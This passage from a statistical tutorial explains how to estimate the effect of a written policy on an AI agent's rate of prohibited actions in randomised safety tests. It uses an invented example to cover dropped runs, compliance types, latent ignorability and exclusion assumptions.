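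| Treatment of dropped runs | Unsafe rate, assigned | Unsafe rate, control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored unsafe | 319/1,000 = 31.9% | 440/1,000 = 44.0% | −12.1 points |
| Scored safe | 169/1,000 = 16.9% | 240/1,000 = 24.0% | −7.1 points |
| Deleted | 169/850 = 19.9% | 240/800 = 30.0% | −10.1 points |

Unlike deletion, the two composite outcomes give every run a score, so randomisation justifies the comparison without any assumption about why runs dropped. The 95% confidence intervals are about −16.3 to −7.9 points when dropped runs count as unsafe and −10.6 to −3.6 when they count as safe.

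However, each interval is for an effect on the composite. The estimate of −12.1 points is the policy's effect on the share of runs that either ended in a recorded prohibited action or dropped. Recorded prohibited actions account for 7.1 of those points. The other 5 come from the lower rate of dropping in the assigned arm, which might be due only to an outage on the day of the control runs.

It is tempting to treat −12.1 and −7.1 as the limits of the effect that the evaluators would have found if every run had finished. To see why they are not, let p₁ be the share of the 150 dropped assigned runs that would have ended in a prohibited action, and p₀ the corresponding share of the 200 dropped control runs. In percentage points, the effect is

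−7.1 + 15p₁ − 20p₀

Scoring every dropped run as unsafe sets both shares to 1, and scoring every one as safe sets both to 0. The effect lies between the two results if the shares are equal, but nothing in the data guarantees that they are. Both rules treat the arms alike, so they don't show how the effect changes when the shares differ. In the earlier example, 91 of the dropped assigned runs and 20 of the dropped control runs would have been unsafe, and the effect is zero. If instead a tenth of the dropped assigned runs and half of the dropped control runs would have been unsafe, the effect is −15.6 points.

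### When "failure" is a cautious score

Many capability tests count a dropped run as a failure. In *SpatialBench*, Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 146 problems in analysing maps of gene activity in tissue, and ran each model three times on each problem. They counted a run as failed if it crashed or reached the limit of 100 steps, and recorded a failure for any run missing from the results. They described the rule as conservative because it penalises models that crash. They also marked crashed runs separately, so another analyst could undo the choice.

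The description is accurate for a single model's success rate, because the rate could only have been the same or higher if every run had finished. The rule is also reasonable when the model causes the stop. All the runs that reached the step limit came from two Grok models, which spent many of their steps on repeated formatting errors. Manual checks attributed those errors to the models rather than to infrastructure bugs.

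The rule is not cautious in a comparison between models. Suppose two models would each solve 40% of the problems, but an outage removes a tenth of the second model's runs at random. The reported rates are then 40% and 36%, and the first model appears better only because its provider had no outage.

Underestimating a dangerous capability is not cautious either. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research organisation Active Site, which tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that could be misused. Active Site randomised 153 people to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group achieved.

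Twenty-five people left early or attended fewer than 35 of the 39 sessions. The full analysis kept all 153 participants and treated these 25 as non-completers. A per-protocol analysis of the other 128, with 64 in each group, appeared beside it. The choice mattered most in the cell culture task:

| Analysis | AI group | Control group | Difference | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (153 people) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.5 points | 0.059 |
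| Per-protocol (128 people) | 79.7% | 62.5% | 17.2 points | 0.025 |

The percentages work out to 53 and 42 successes in the full analysis, and 51 and 40 in the per-protocol analysis. Two people in each group seem to have been counted as successes in cell culture despite their poor attendance, so non-completers were not automatically counted as failures in every task.

Whether the others had missing outcomes depends on the question. If the outcome is success in the laboratory during the eight weeks, someone who left without succeeding has a known outcome. If the outcome is what people could achieve by attending throughout, it is missing for those who left. Hong and colleagues took the first approach, a treatment policy strategy, for success and the second, a hypothetical strategy, for the time people took to succeed. In the analysis of time, they treated departure as the end of observation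 rather than as a failure.

The per-protocol analysis compares people who stayed in the AI group with people who stayed in the control group. These may be different sorts of people, so the analysis does not estimate the effect among those who would stay whichever group they were assigned to. It excluded only 13 people in the AI group and 12 in the control group. Those numbers are reassuring, but the people excluded may still have differed between the groups.

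In this trial, a small effect is the reassuring result. Counting people who left as failures tends to bring the two success rates closer together, so it protects more against reporting a danger that doesn't exist than against missing a real one. The FDA similarly warns that in drug trials meant to show that two treatments are equally good, analysing everyone randomised is generally not conservative, because patients who abandon their treatments can make the groups look alike.

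In a safety test, a run that fails at its task can still count as safe, so an intervention could lower the unsafe rate by breaking the agent. If the written policy were so long that every run assigned to it crashed at the start, the unsafe rate in that arm would be 0%, compared with 24.0% in the control arm, a far larger reduction than the real policy achieves.

Scoring dropped runs as unsafe removes this reward and gives a cautious estimate of each arm's unsafe rate, but not of the policy's effect. Because more control runs dropped, this rule adds more unsafe runs to the control arm and makes the policy look better, with an estimated effect of −12.1 points instead of −7.1. To guard against overstating the policy's benefit, an evaluator would have to score dropped runs as unsafe in the assigned arm and safe in the control arm.

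## Compliance types and whether AI runs have them

Comparing the runs that consulted the written policy with the rest can mislead a developer about whether the policy works when an agent reads it, because the agent's own behaviour determined which runs fell into each group. Principal stratification instead groups runs by what the agent would do under both assignments. Let S(1) be 1 if the agent would consult the policy when the evaluators assign the run to it, and 0 if not. Let S(0) be the corresponding value for the control condition. The four combinations of these values are the compliance types, also called principal strata.

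| Compliance type | S(0) | S(1) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | 0 | 1 | Consults the policy only if assigned to it |
| Never-taker | 0 | 0 | Does not consult it under either assignment |
| Always-taker | 1 | 1 | Consults it under either assignment |
| Defier | 1 | 0 | Consults it only if not assigned to it |

Angrist, Imbens and Rubin developed the idea in 1996 for trials in which people ignore their assignment, and Frangakis and Rubin named the general method in 2002, according to the lecture slides *Principal Stratification*.

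Assignment does not change a run's compliance type, just as it does not change whether a run belongs to the always-finishing stratum. It can change observed uptake, which is S(1) in an assigned run and S(0) in a control run, so a complier's uptake is 1 if assigned and 0 if not. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022), in *Multiply robust estimation of causal effects under principal ignorability*, therefore treat a stratum like a characteristic measured before treatment. The effect within a stratum is an ordinary subgroup effect, and random assignment gives both arms the same mix of types, apart from chance. But each run takes place under only one assignment, so its type is often hidden.

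### The complier effect with complete data

Monotonicity is the assumption that S(1) is never lower than S(0), so assignment to the policy never stops an agent from consulting it. This rules out defiers. The assumption holds by design in the invented test because control agents cannot reach the policy, so S(0) is 0 in every run. Statisticians call this one-sided noncompliance, and it also rules out always-takers, leaving only compliers and never-takers. We therefore know the type of every assigned run, since the 600 that consulted the policy were compliers and the 400 that did not were never-takers, but a control run could be either.

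Critics of principal strata often object that nobody can identify who belongs to them. At the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, the biostatistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen raised this objection about people who would catch HIV whether or not they were vaccinated. He considered compliers less of a problem in trials where the control group has no access to the treatment.

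Let π be the share of compliers, here 60%. The intention-to-treat effect is an average over both types:

intention-to-treat effect = π × (effect on compliers) + (1 − π) × (effect on never-takers)

Outcome exclusion is the assumption that assignment does not change the outcomes of never-takers. The last term is then zero, and

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / π

Suppose that no runs had dropped and that the unsafe rates among the finished runs applied to all 2,000. Then 60 of the 600 assigned compliers, 160 of the 400 assigned never-takers and 300 of the 1,000 control runs would be unsafe. The intention-to-treat effect would be 22.0% − 30.0% = −8.0 points, and the complier effect would be −8.0/0.6 = −13.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −19.6 to −7.1.

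Counting the control runs gives the same answer. About 400 of them are never-takers, and outcome exclusion implies that about 160 of those are unsafe. That leaves 140 unsafe runs among 600 compliers, or 23.3%, compared with 10.0% in the assigned arm. The per-protocol analysis gave −20.0 points because it used the whole control arm's 30.0% as the baseline for compliers.

Outcome exclusion is easiest to defend in a double-blind drug trial, where patients who skip their pills don't know whether the pills were real. The office agent is not blinded. Its instructions mention a policy, which may make it more careful even if it never opens the policy. If the mention alone lowered the unsafe rate among never-takers from 45% to 40%, it would account for 2 of the 8 points, and the complier effect would be −10.0 points instead of −13.3.

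Evaluators could avoid this problem with a placebo. Control runs would get the same instruction and the same tool, but the tool would return an irrelevant document. The two arms would be identical until the agent opened the document, so evaluators could use the log to identify compliers in both arms and compare them directly. The irrelevant document would have to leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, which a confusing one might not do.

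Data can refute outcome exclusion but not confirm it. *Transparent Parametrizations of Models for Potential Outcomes* (Richardson, Evans and Robins, 2011) derives a check for trials with one-sided noncompliance. If outcome exclusion holds, never-takers with a given outcome cannot make up a larger share of the assigned arm than everyone with that outcome makes up of the control arm. The complete version of the invented test passes this check. Never-takers with unsafe runs make up 16% of the assigned arm, while unsafe runs make up 30% of the control arm, and the corresponding figures for safe runs are 24% and 70%.

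Richardson and colleagues' example, a trial of the cholesterol drug cholestyramine, comes much closer to failing. Patients who improved without taking the drug made up 7.3% of the assigned group, while 8.1% of the control group improved. Allowing for chance, they put the probability of a violation at 0.38. One explanation they consider is that an earlier analyst had reduced the measured dose to a yes or no, so some patients counted as never-takers may have taken some of the drug. The same could happen with an agent that sees a preview of the policy in its search results but never opens the document.

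### The task, the seed or the run

All of this assumes that each run has a type. *Bayesian Causal Methods for Environmental Accountability Studies with Heterogeneous Effects*, which applies the method to counties under air-quality rules, describes a stratum as an inherent characteristic of the unit. That is also plausible for a patient who dislikes taking pills. But a language model usually picks each token at random, using probabilities it has computed, and a different token early in a run can lead to a different tool call.

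The variation between runs is large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, ten per task for each configuration. They estimate that one agent would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so its result would vary on more than a third of tasks. They measured success rather than uptake, but a decision to open a policy comes from the same sampling. Some behaviour is more stable. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, scores on an expense-claim task differed sharply between runs of the same model, yet one model scored 0.10 in all three of its runs.

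If the unit is the task, most tasks may have no compliance type, because the definitions only fit tasks on which the agent always or never consults the policy. When an agent consults the policy in 60% of its attempts at a task, S(1) for that task is neither 0 nor 1.

Fixing the random seed, the number from which software generates its sequence of random draws, would give a task a definite compliance type, but that type would depend on the seed as much as on the task. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a model's output is fully determined once its weights, input, sampling procedure, random state and numerical environment are fixed. A task with a fixed seed would then have a definite S(1) and S(0), and evaluators could observe both by running it under each assignment. However, the same task could be a complier with one seed and a never-taker with the next.

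Evaluators randomise runs, so the single run is the natural unit. It includes the seed, the state of the server and whatever the environment contained at the time. Evaluators observe S(1) for a run assigned to the intervention. For a control run, S(1) is what the agent would have done if it had been assigned to the intervention. An analyst can assume that S(1) has a definite value for a control run, but if the sampler would have drawn fresh random numbers, there may be only a probability that the agent would have consulted the policy.

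### When types are probabilities

The ratio of the intention-to-treat effect to uptake has a causal meaning even if no run has a definite compliance type. Small, Tan and colleagues (2014), in *Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic*, showed this for people whose response to an assignment depends partly on chance. One of their examples is the random assignment of cases to judges. In one set of parole hearings, judges granted about 65% of applications just after a food break and almost none just before the next one, so the effect of being assigned a particular judge depended on the time of day.

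They replace monotonicity with stochastic monotonicity. Imagine grouping units by every unmeasured factor that affects both uptake and outcome. Within each group, assignment must not lower the probability of uptake. If τ is the average effect of consulting the policy in a group and w is the increase in the probability of uptake that assignment brings, then

intention-to-treat effect / increase in uptake = average of (w × τ) / average of w

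The result is an average effect that gives more weight to groups whose uptake depends more on assignment. With fixed types, w is 1 for compliers and 0 for never-takers, so the formula gives the ordinary complier effect.

Suppose the agent always consults the policy on half of the tasks, where reading it lowers the unsafe rate by 12 points. On the other half, it consults the policy in 20% of runs, where reading it lowers the rate by 20 points. Overall uptake is 60% and the intention-to-treat effect is −8.0 points, as before, so the ratio is again −13.3. This ratio is the average effect of reading the policy across the runs where agents read it. It differs from the effect on a fixed set of complying tasks and from the −16 points that the developer would see if every agent read the policy.

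The stochastic version also requires weaker assumptions about individual runs. Some runs may open with cautious reasoning, which makes the agent both more likely to consult the policy and less likely to do anything prohibited. The analyst doesn't need to know whether a particular control run would have opened the same way if assigned, as long as cautious openings are equally common in both arms. But the assigned instructions might make cautious openings more common, in which case part of the intention-to-treat effect would come from the instructions rather than the policy. Probabilistic types therefore don't remove the worry about outcome exclusion.

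### Replaying the random numbers

An evaluator might still hope to discover what a control run would have done under the intervention by repeating it with the same random numbers. In Gumbel-max sampling, the software adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each candidate token's score and selects the token with the highest total. Tokens appear as often as under ordinary sampling, but the software can store the random numbers or regenerate them later.

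Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, used this technique to see how a finished text would have continued after a change. They renamed the captain in a short story from Lyra to Maeve and replayed the same numbers. The new story followed the original for more than a sentence before diverging, whereas with fresh numbers it diverged after only a few tokens. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the technique to student writing. An evaluator could take a control run of the office agent, add the policy instruction and tool, and replay the stored numbers to see whether the agent consults the policy.

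The answer would depend on the sampler. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, stress that two causal models can agree about the results of every intervention and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. To see why, suppose that control agents could also reach the policy, and that on one task the agent consults it in 60% of assigned runs and 15% of control runs. At least three mixtures of types fit those rates:

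| How chance in one arm relates to chance in the other | Compliers | Always-takers | Never-takers | Defiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared: a run that consults as a control always consults if assigned | 45% | 15% | 40% | 0% |
| Independent | 51% | 9% | 34% | 6% |
| Opposed: a run that consults as a control never consults if assigned | 60% | 0% | 25% | 15% |

When the agent makes a single choice between two tokens, Gumbel-max sampling always produces the shared pattern, so a replay that found no defiers would reflect the sampler's design and would not be evidence about the agent. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that the property responsible, which favours the original token unless its relative chances fall, may not suit every application.

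In the invented test, control agents can't consult the policy, so compliers make up 60% of runs regardless of how the randomness in the two arms is related. That relationship still affects which control runs are compliers, and therefore whether most of the unsafe control runs are compliers.

Shared random numbers are more useful for estimating averages. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of models the same random numbers. This changes which outputs occur together but not how often each model produces a given output, so the average difference in score stays the same. They needed up to 75% fewer samples to estimate that difference, but the share of head-to-head comparisons each model won changed. An intention-to-treat effect is an average difference, so the choice of sampler would not change it. The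 share of defiers, like a win rate, depends on the pairing.

### Servers and live environments

A replay works only if nothing else varies, but on ordinary servers something usually does. Bjarnason and colleagues also ran their agents at temperature 0, where the model should always choose its most probable token and the seed should not matter, but the results still varied. In one pair of runs, the text matched for 93 tokens before one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The agents then issued different first commands, and only one solved the task.

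A major cause, as Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoRun*, is that servers process requests from many users in one batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because each addition involves rounding, a different order can give a slightly different total and occasionally a different token. Whether a run consults the policy could therefore depend on other users' requests.

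Engineers can make a model's output deterministic, but this slows the system. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that throughput fell by 56% when one request in a batch of 11 required deterministic output, and suggests that this may be why deterministic serving is largely confined to debugging and verification. Zhao and colleagues' system is faster than earlier deterministic methods, but it guarantees identical output only with the same hardware, software and configuration. An evaluator who runs an open model on a private machine could meet those conditions, but one who tests a model through a provider's public service generally could not.

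Agents also act on things outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed cannot keep a webpage or database row unchanged or prevent a timeout. Evaluators can substitute recorded responses for live services, but a recording covers only the requests the agent made the first time, and an agent with access to the policy may make others. A seed also doesn't determine whether the provider has an outage, so a replay can't establish whether a dropped control run would also have dropped if assigned to treatment.

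### What repeated runs reveal

Even without replay, evaluators can run the same task many times in both arms and estimate how often the agent consults the policy, finishes and takes a prohibited action on that task. Trials with people lack this advantage because doctors cannot treat the same patient repeatedly from the same starting point.

Such estimates can distinguish between cases with the same overall uptake. An uptake of 60% could mean that the agent always consults the policy on 60% of tasks and never on the others. The task would then identify the type of every control run, and evaluators could compare compliers in the two arms directly. An uptake of 60% could also mean that the agent consults the policy 60% of the time on every task, in which case the task gives no information about a run's type. Evaluators need a fair number of runs per task to tell these cases apart, since six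 consultations in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 83%.

On a task with intermediate uptake, repeating the runs cannot reveal whether a particular control run is a complier or a never-taker. Suppose the agent consults the policy in 60% of assigned runs and 20% of control runs drop. The dropped control runs could all be compliers, in which case a third of compliers dropped, or all never-takers, in which case half of never-takers dropped. Both cases would produce the same 60% and 20%, even with a million runs in each arm. Latent ignorability allows dropping to depend on type, so an analysis that assumes it has to account for this uncertainty.

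Jiang and colleagues discuss principal ignorability, the assumption that units with the same measured characteristics have the same expected outcome whichever of the relevant types they belong to. If the measured characteristic is the task, would-be compliers and never-takers have the same unsafe rate in control runs of the same task. Evaluators could then use each task's control rate as the baseline for its compliers and would not need outcome exclusion. The assumption fails if cautious openings make an agent both more likely to consult the policy and less likely to break a rule. Jiang and colleagues warn that observed data cannot validate it.

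### Defiers

Defiers are possible if control agents can reach the policy. For example, an agent in the control group might find the policy in a shared folder, but the same agent, if told to use a tool, might get an error message and give up.

Kédagni, Wu and Cui (2024), in *Robust Identification in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance*, drop monotonicity and ask how many defiers the data allow. The share of defiers can't exceed either uptake in the control arm or non-uptake in the assigned arm, because defiers consult the policy only when they are in the control arm. With 15% uptake among control runs and 40% non-uptake among assigned runs, at most 15% of runs are defiers. In the invented test the limit is zero. When Kédagni and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that gave people randomly assigned information, they found that random assignment, monotonicity and outcome exclusion could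 not all be true. Dropping either monotonicity or outcome exclusion removed the conflict, so the data did not show which assumption had failed.

Defiers that arise only from sampling are not a problem for the ratio if stochastic monotonicity holds. *Nonparametric identification and efficient estimation of causal effects with instrumental variables* (2024) extends this result to more settings. Systematic defiance is more serious because tasks on which the instruction lowers uptake receive negative weight. Small and colleagues note that the ratio can then have the wrong sign even when the treatment helps everyone. Evaluators can look for systematic defiance by repeating runs and comparing uptake between the arms on each task. This would reveal tasks on which the instruction lowers uptake overall, but not whether it lowers uptake in a minority of runs within a task.

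## How latent ignorability yields a point estimate

The complier effect of −13.3 points calculated earlier depended on assuming that no runs had dropped and that the unsafe rates among the finished runs applied to all 2,000. In the invented test, 350 outcomes are actually missing, and analysts have to assume something about them to estimate even the intention-to-treat effect. Frangakis and Rubin proposed one such assumption, latent ignorability, in 1999. It lets a run's chance of dropping depend on its compliance type, even in the control arm, where nobody can observe the type.

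### Dropping that depends on compliance type

Let C be a run's compliance type, which in the invented test is either complier or never-taker. Let X stand for anything the evaluators know about a run before it starts, such as its task. With ⊥ meaning "is independent of" and the vertical bar meaning "among runs with the same", the two assumptions are:

Missing at random: R ⊥ Y | X, Z, S

Latent ignorability: R ⊥ Y | X, Z, C

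Latent ignorability differs only in using compliance type, C, in place of observed uptake, S. In the assigned arm this makes no difference, because uptake reveals a run's type. Under both assumptions, assigned compliers and never-takers can drop at different rates (here 5% and 30%), but the dropped runs of each type must resemble the finished runs of the same type. So 40% of the 120 dropped never-takers and 10% of the 30 dropped compliers would have been unsafe, for a total of 51 of the 150 dropped runs. Latent ignorability therefore rules out the earlier scenario in which 91 of them would have been unsafe, although the data do not.

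In the control arm, S is 0 for every run, so missing at random and latent ignorability differ. Missing at random requires dropped and finished control runs on a given task to have the same unsafe rate, but latent ignorability requires this only within each type. If never-takers are more dangerous and also drop more often, the dropped control runs can be more dangerous as a group than the finished ones.

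Barnard, Frangakis and colleagues, in *Principal Stratification Approach to Broken Randomized Experiments* (2003), explain the intuition with a trial of school vouchers in which some children missed the final test. Among children of the same type with similar backgrounds, chance alone could decide who turns up. It probably doesn't explain differences in attendance between types, because families that use an offered voucher are likely to differ from other families in how reliably they attend tests. An office agent might show a similar pattern if the habits that lead it to open the policy also keep its runs short enough to finish.

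Both assumptions fail if the outcome itself causes runs to drop. For example, if paying a forbidden refund sometimes crashes the simulated workplace, compliers who pay it will drop more often than compliers who do not. Latent ignorability also requires runs of each type to have some chance of finishing in each arm. Otherwise, no finished runs could represent the dropped ones.

Statisticians have usually described latent ignorability as a weaker assumption than missing at random (MAR), but Nguyen (2024) uses causal graphs in *In defense of MAR over latent ignorability (or latent MAR)* to argue that latent ignorability is harder to satisfy.

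### Two equations with four unknowns

Latent ignorability settles the assigned arm, where the unsafe rate would have been 22.0% if every run had finished. It does not settle the control arm, which contains about 600 compliers and 400 never-takers. The evaluators still don't know four things about them:

- f_c, the share of control compliers that finish
- f_n, the share of control never-takers that finish
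- u_c, the unsafe rate among control compliers
- u_n, the unsafe rate among control never-takers

The data supply two facts. Of all control runs, 80% finished, and 24% both finished and were unsafe. Each fact is a mixture of the two types:

Completion: 0.6 f_c + 0.4 f_n = 0.80

Outcomes: 0.6 f_c u_c + 0.4 f_n u_n = 0.24

Latent ignorability justifies using the same u_c for finished compliers and for all compliers, and likewise for never-takers. Without it, the dropped runs would have separate unsafe rates, and the data contain no information about those rates.

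The two equations still have many solutions. Suppose that 80% of each type finishes. Control compliers could then be unsafe 10% of the time and never-takers 60%, in which case the policy has no effect on compliers. Or both types could be unsafe 30% of the time, in which case the policy lowers the compliers' rate by 20 points. Nguyen and colleagues show that the same pair of equations arises within every group of runs with the same covariates. Analysts generally need two further assumptions, one to solve the completion equation and one to solve the outcome equation.

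They already have a candidate for the outcome equation. Outcome exclusion sets u_n to the 40% observed among assigned never-takers. Three unknowns remain.

### Solving the equations with compound exclusion

To get a point estimate, Frangakis and Rubin also assumed response exclusion, which means that assignment does not change whether never-takers' outcomes are recorded. Response exclusion and outcome exclusion together are called compound exclusion. Under compound exclusion, an agent that would never open the policy behaves the same way, and finishes equally often, whether or not its instructions mention the policy.

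The control arm and the assigned arm are the same size, so the calculation needs only subtraction:

1. Among the 400 assigned never-takers, 280 runs finished and 112 of those were unsafe.
2. Under compound exclusion, the roughly 400 never-takers in the control arm also supply 280 finished runs, 112 of them unsafe.
3. The control arm had 800 finished runs in all, 240 of them unsafe. Subtracting the never-takers leaves 520 finished compliers, of which 128 were unsafe.
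4. The unsafe rate among control compliers is therefore 128/520 = 24.6%.
5. Assigned compliers had an unsafe rate of 10.0%, so the complier effect is 10.0 − 24.6 = −14.6 points.
6. Never-takers are unaffected and compliers make up 60% of runs, so the intention-to-treat effect is 0.6 × −14.6 = −8.8 points.

For arms of unequal size, the same steps work with shares instead of counts:

u_c = [P(R = 1, Y = 1 | Z = 0) − P(S = 0, R = 1, Y = 1 | Z = 1)] / [P(R = 1 | Z = 0) − P(S = 0, R = 1 | Z = 1)]

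Here that is (0.240 − 0.112)/(0.800 − 0.280) = 0.246. *Handling Missing Data in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance* (Jo, Ginexi and Ialongo, 2010) gives an equivalent formula and versions for other assumptions about completion.

The solution also gives estimates of the dropped runs' missing outcomes. Of the 200 dropped control runs, 80 were compliers and 120 were never-takers, and about 68 of the 200 would have been unsafe. Adding these to the 240 recorded unsafe runs brings the control arm's rate to 30.8%, compared with 22.0% in the assigned arm, again a difference of −8.8 points. Compliance types therefore matter even to an evaluator who only wants the intention-to-treat effect, because they determine how many of the dropped runs would have been unsafe.

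If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the complier effect is about −21.0 to −8.3 points.

Subtraction is harder when completion and behaviour vary between tasks, because analysts have to solve the equations separately for each kind of task and average the results, giving more weight to tasks with more compliers. Some kinds of task may have only a handful of runs, so analysts usually fit one statistical model to all the runs. O'Malley and Normand (2005), in *Likelihood Methods for Treatment Noncompliance and Subsequent Nonresponse in Randomized Trials*, tested one such method on simulated data. It compared favourably with the simple calculation and with the standard intention-to-treat estimate, even when latent ignorability and compound exclusion did not hold, though this does not show that its estimates were unbiased.

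Peng, Little and Raghunathan (2004), in *An Extended General Location Model for Causal Inferences*, describe the method as assuming less than missing at random does about how dropping relates to outcomes, but more about never-takers. Under missing at random, analysts need only outcome exclusion to estimate a complier effect.

### Other assumptions about completion

Response exclusion is one of several ways to solve the completion equation. Mealli and colleagues proposed a similar assumption about compliers instead, that assignment doesn't change their completion rate but may change the never-takers'. Jo and colleagues call this stable complier response. In the invented test, 95% of compliers would then finish in each arm. They account for 570 of the 800 finished control runs, which leaves 230 for never-takers, 92 of them unsafe. Of the compliers' 570 runs, 148 are unsafe, or 26.0%, so the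 complier effect is −16.0 points.

Response exclusion suits cases where assignment changes nothing for participants who ignore it. Stable complier response suits cases where people who follow one instruction also follow others, such as a request to fill in a questionnaire. Together, the two assumptions imply that the same share of runs finishes in both arms. Here 85% finished in the assigned arm and only 80% in the control arm, so analysts cannot adopt both.

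Nguyen and colleagues add assumptions about how the two types compare within the control arm. The simplest is that compliers and never-takers with the same covariates are equally likely to finish when assigned to control. Combined with latent ignorability, this makes the outcomes missing at random. With 80% of each type finishing, compliers account for 480 of the finished control runs, 112 of them unsafe, and the complier effect is −13.3 points. The earlier calculation gave the same figure because it implicitly assumed that outcomes were missing at random.

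Another of their proposals, proportional response odds, assumes that the ratio of compliers' odds of finishing to never-takers' odds is the same in both arms. The odds of finishing are the number of runs that finish divided by the number that drop. In the assigned arm, these are 19 to 1 for compliers and 7 to 3 for never-takers, a ratio of about 8.1. With the same ratio in the control arm, about 556 compliers and 244 never-takers would finish there.

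All the estimates below use latent ignorability and outcome exclusion, and differ only in the assumption about completion.

| Assumption about completion | Control compliers finished, of 600 | Control never-takers finished, of 400 | Unsafe rate, control compliers | Complier effect | Intention-to-treat effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal completion in control (missing at random) | 480 (80%) | 320 (80%) | 23.3% | −13.3 points | −8.0 points |
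| Response exclusion | 520 (87%) | 280 (70%) | 24.6% | −14.6 points | −8.8 points |
| Proportional response odds | 556 (93%) | 244 (61%) | 25.6% | −15.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Stable complier response | 570 (95%) | 230 (58%) | 26.0% | −16.0 points | −9.6 points |

The differences all come from F, the number of compliers among the 800 finished control runs. The other 800 − F finished runs were never-takers, and 40% of those were unsafe. Subtracting the never-takers' unsafe runs from the total of 240 leaves 0.4F − 80 for the compliers, so their unsafe rate without the policy is 40% − 80/F. This rate rises with F, which makes the policy appear more effective.

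The 200 dropped control runs limit how much F can vary. If all of them were compliers, F would be 400, the complier effect −10.0 points and the intention-to-treat effect −6.0. If all of them were never-takers, F would be 600 and the effects −16.7 and −10.0. An evaluator who accepts latent ignorability and outcome exclusion, but has no opinion about which type dropped more often, can still report a range of −16.7 to −10.0 for the complier effect. This range lies inside the confidence interval around −14.6, so at this sample size sampling error matters more than the choice of completion assumption, though more runs would narrow only the confidence interval.

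The direction of the differences depends on the data. In the invented test, never-takers have a higher unsafe rate (40%) than the control arm as a whole (30%), so counting more compliers among the finished runs enlarges the effect. If never-takers had the lower rate, counting more compliers would shrink it. If the rates were equal, the choice of completion assumption would make no difference. An evaluator can compare the two rates to see which case applies before solving anything.

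### When the data contradict the assumption

The data can contradict response exclusion. The assumption implies that 280 never-taker runs finished in the control arm, which would be impossible if only 250 control runs had finished in total. The assumption would also fail if more than 880 control runs had finished, because subtracting the 280 never-takers would leave over 600 finished compliers, more than the arm contains.

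Compound exclusion as a whole allows a slightly stricter check. The 400 assigned never-takers divide into 112 unsafe runs, 168 safe runs and 120 dropped runs. If assignment does not affect them, the control arm should contain at least that many of each. It contains 240 unsafe, 560 safe and 200 dropped runs, so the invented data pass the check, although this does not confirm the assumption. A narrow failure wouldn't be conclusive either. If only 250 control runs had finished, the shortfall of 30 from the 280 finished never-taker runs would be only about one and a half standard errors.

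An analyst who uses the formula for u_c directly may miss the contradiction. If 95 of the 250 finished runs were unsafe, the formula would give (95 − 112)/(250 − 280) = 57%, which looks like an ordinary unsafe rate but describes −17 unsafe runs out of −30. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers overlooked the problem because they derived the final estimate without working out the completion rates first. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the failure can occur at some covariate values and not others, so the calculation might fail for one difficult group of tasks even when the totals for a test look fine.

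Their repair, which they call near-stable response, keeps the assumption wherever it gives a possible completion rate. Otherwise it uses the nearest permitted rate, which is 100% if the implied rate is too high and some small positive number if it is too low. If 900 control runs finished, for example, response exclusion would imply that 620 of the 600 compliers finished. The repaired version has all 600 finishing and raises the never-takers' completion rate from 70% to 75% to account for the other 300. Stable complier response has the same problem with the two groups' roles reversed, and the same repair applies.

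Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a simple ad hoc fix, and it works best when the violation is small or affects few tasks. It brings the completion rates into the possible range, but the unsafe rates can still be impossible. In the case with 250 finished runs, setting the compliers' completion rate to 1% leaves 244 finished never-takers. If 40% of them were unsafe, that would be about 98 runs, more than the 95 unsafe runs in the whole arm. A large violation across the whole test is better treated as evidence that assignment changed how never-takers finish or behave.

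### Principal ignorability as another route

Analysts who doubt outcome exclusion can replace it with principal ignorability, which Jiang and colleagues discuss. Nguyen and colleagues show that latent ignorability is then the only assumption needed about completion. If compliers and never-takers with the same covariates have the same unsafe rate under control, it does not matter how many of the finished control runs belong to each type. The outcomes are then missing at random, and the finished control runs provide the baseline for both types.

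In the invented test, with no covariates, this baseline is 30.0%. The complier effect is then −20.0 points, the same as in the per-protocol analysis. The effect on never-takers is 40.0 − 30.0 = +10.0 points, which would mean that being told about a policy makes agents that never open it considerably more dangerous. That is possible but odd. A simpler explanation is that agents skip the policy on tasks where they are more likely to break a rule anyway. The two types would then differ in the control arm too. Principal ignorability could still hold within tasks, so the assumption depends on good covariates.

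The intention-to-treat effect under principal ignorability is 0.6 × −20.0 + 0.4 × 10.0 = −8.0 points, the same as in the first row of the table. The two match because, once outcomes are missing at random, the finished runs determine the intention-to-treat effect, and the remaining assumptions only divide it between compliers and never-takers. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the assumption about outcomes separately from the assumption about completion. Assignment could still affect whether never-takers finish, even when there is a good argument that it leaves their behaviour unchanged.

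### School vouchers in New York

Statisticians developed these methods for trials with people, where participants ignored their assignment and then failed to provide an outcome. Barnard and colleagues studied a 1997 lottery for $1,400 private-school scholarships. More than 20,000 students from low-income families applied for 1,300 scholarships. The analysis covered 1,050 children, all from families with one child in the programme.

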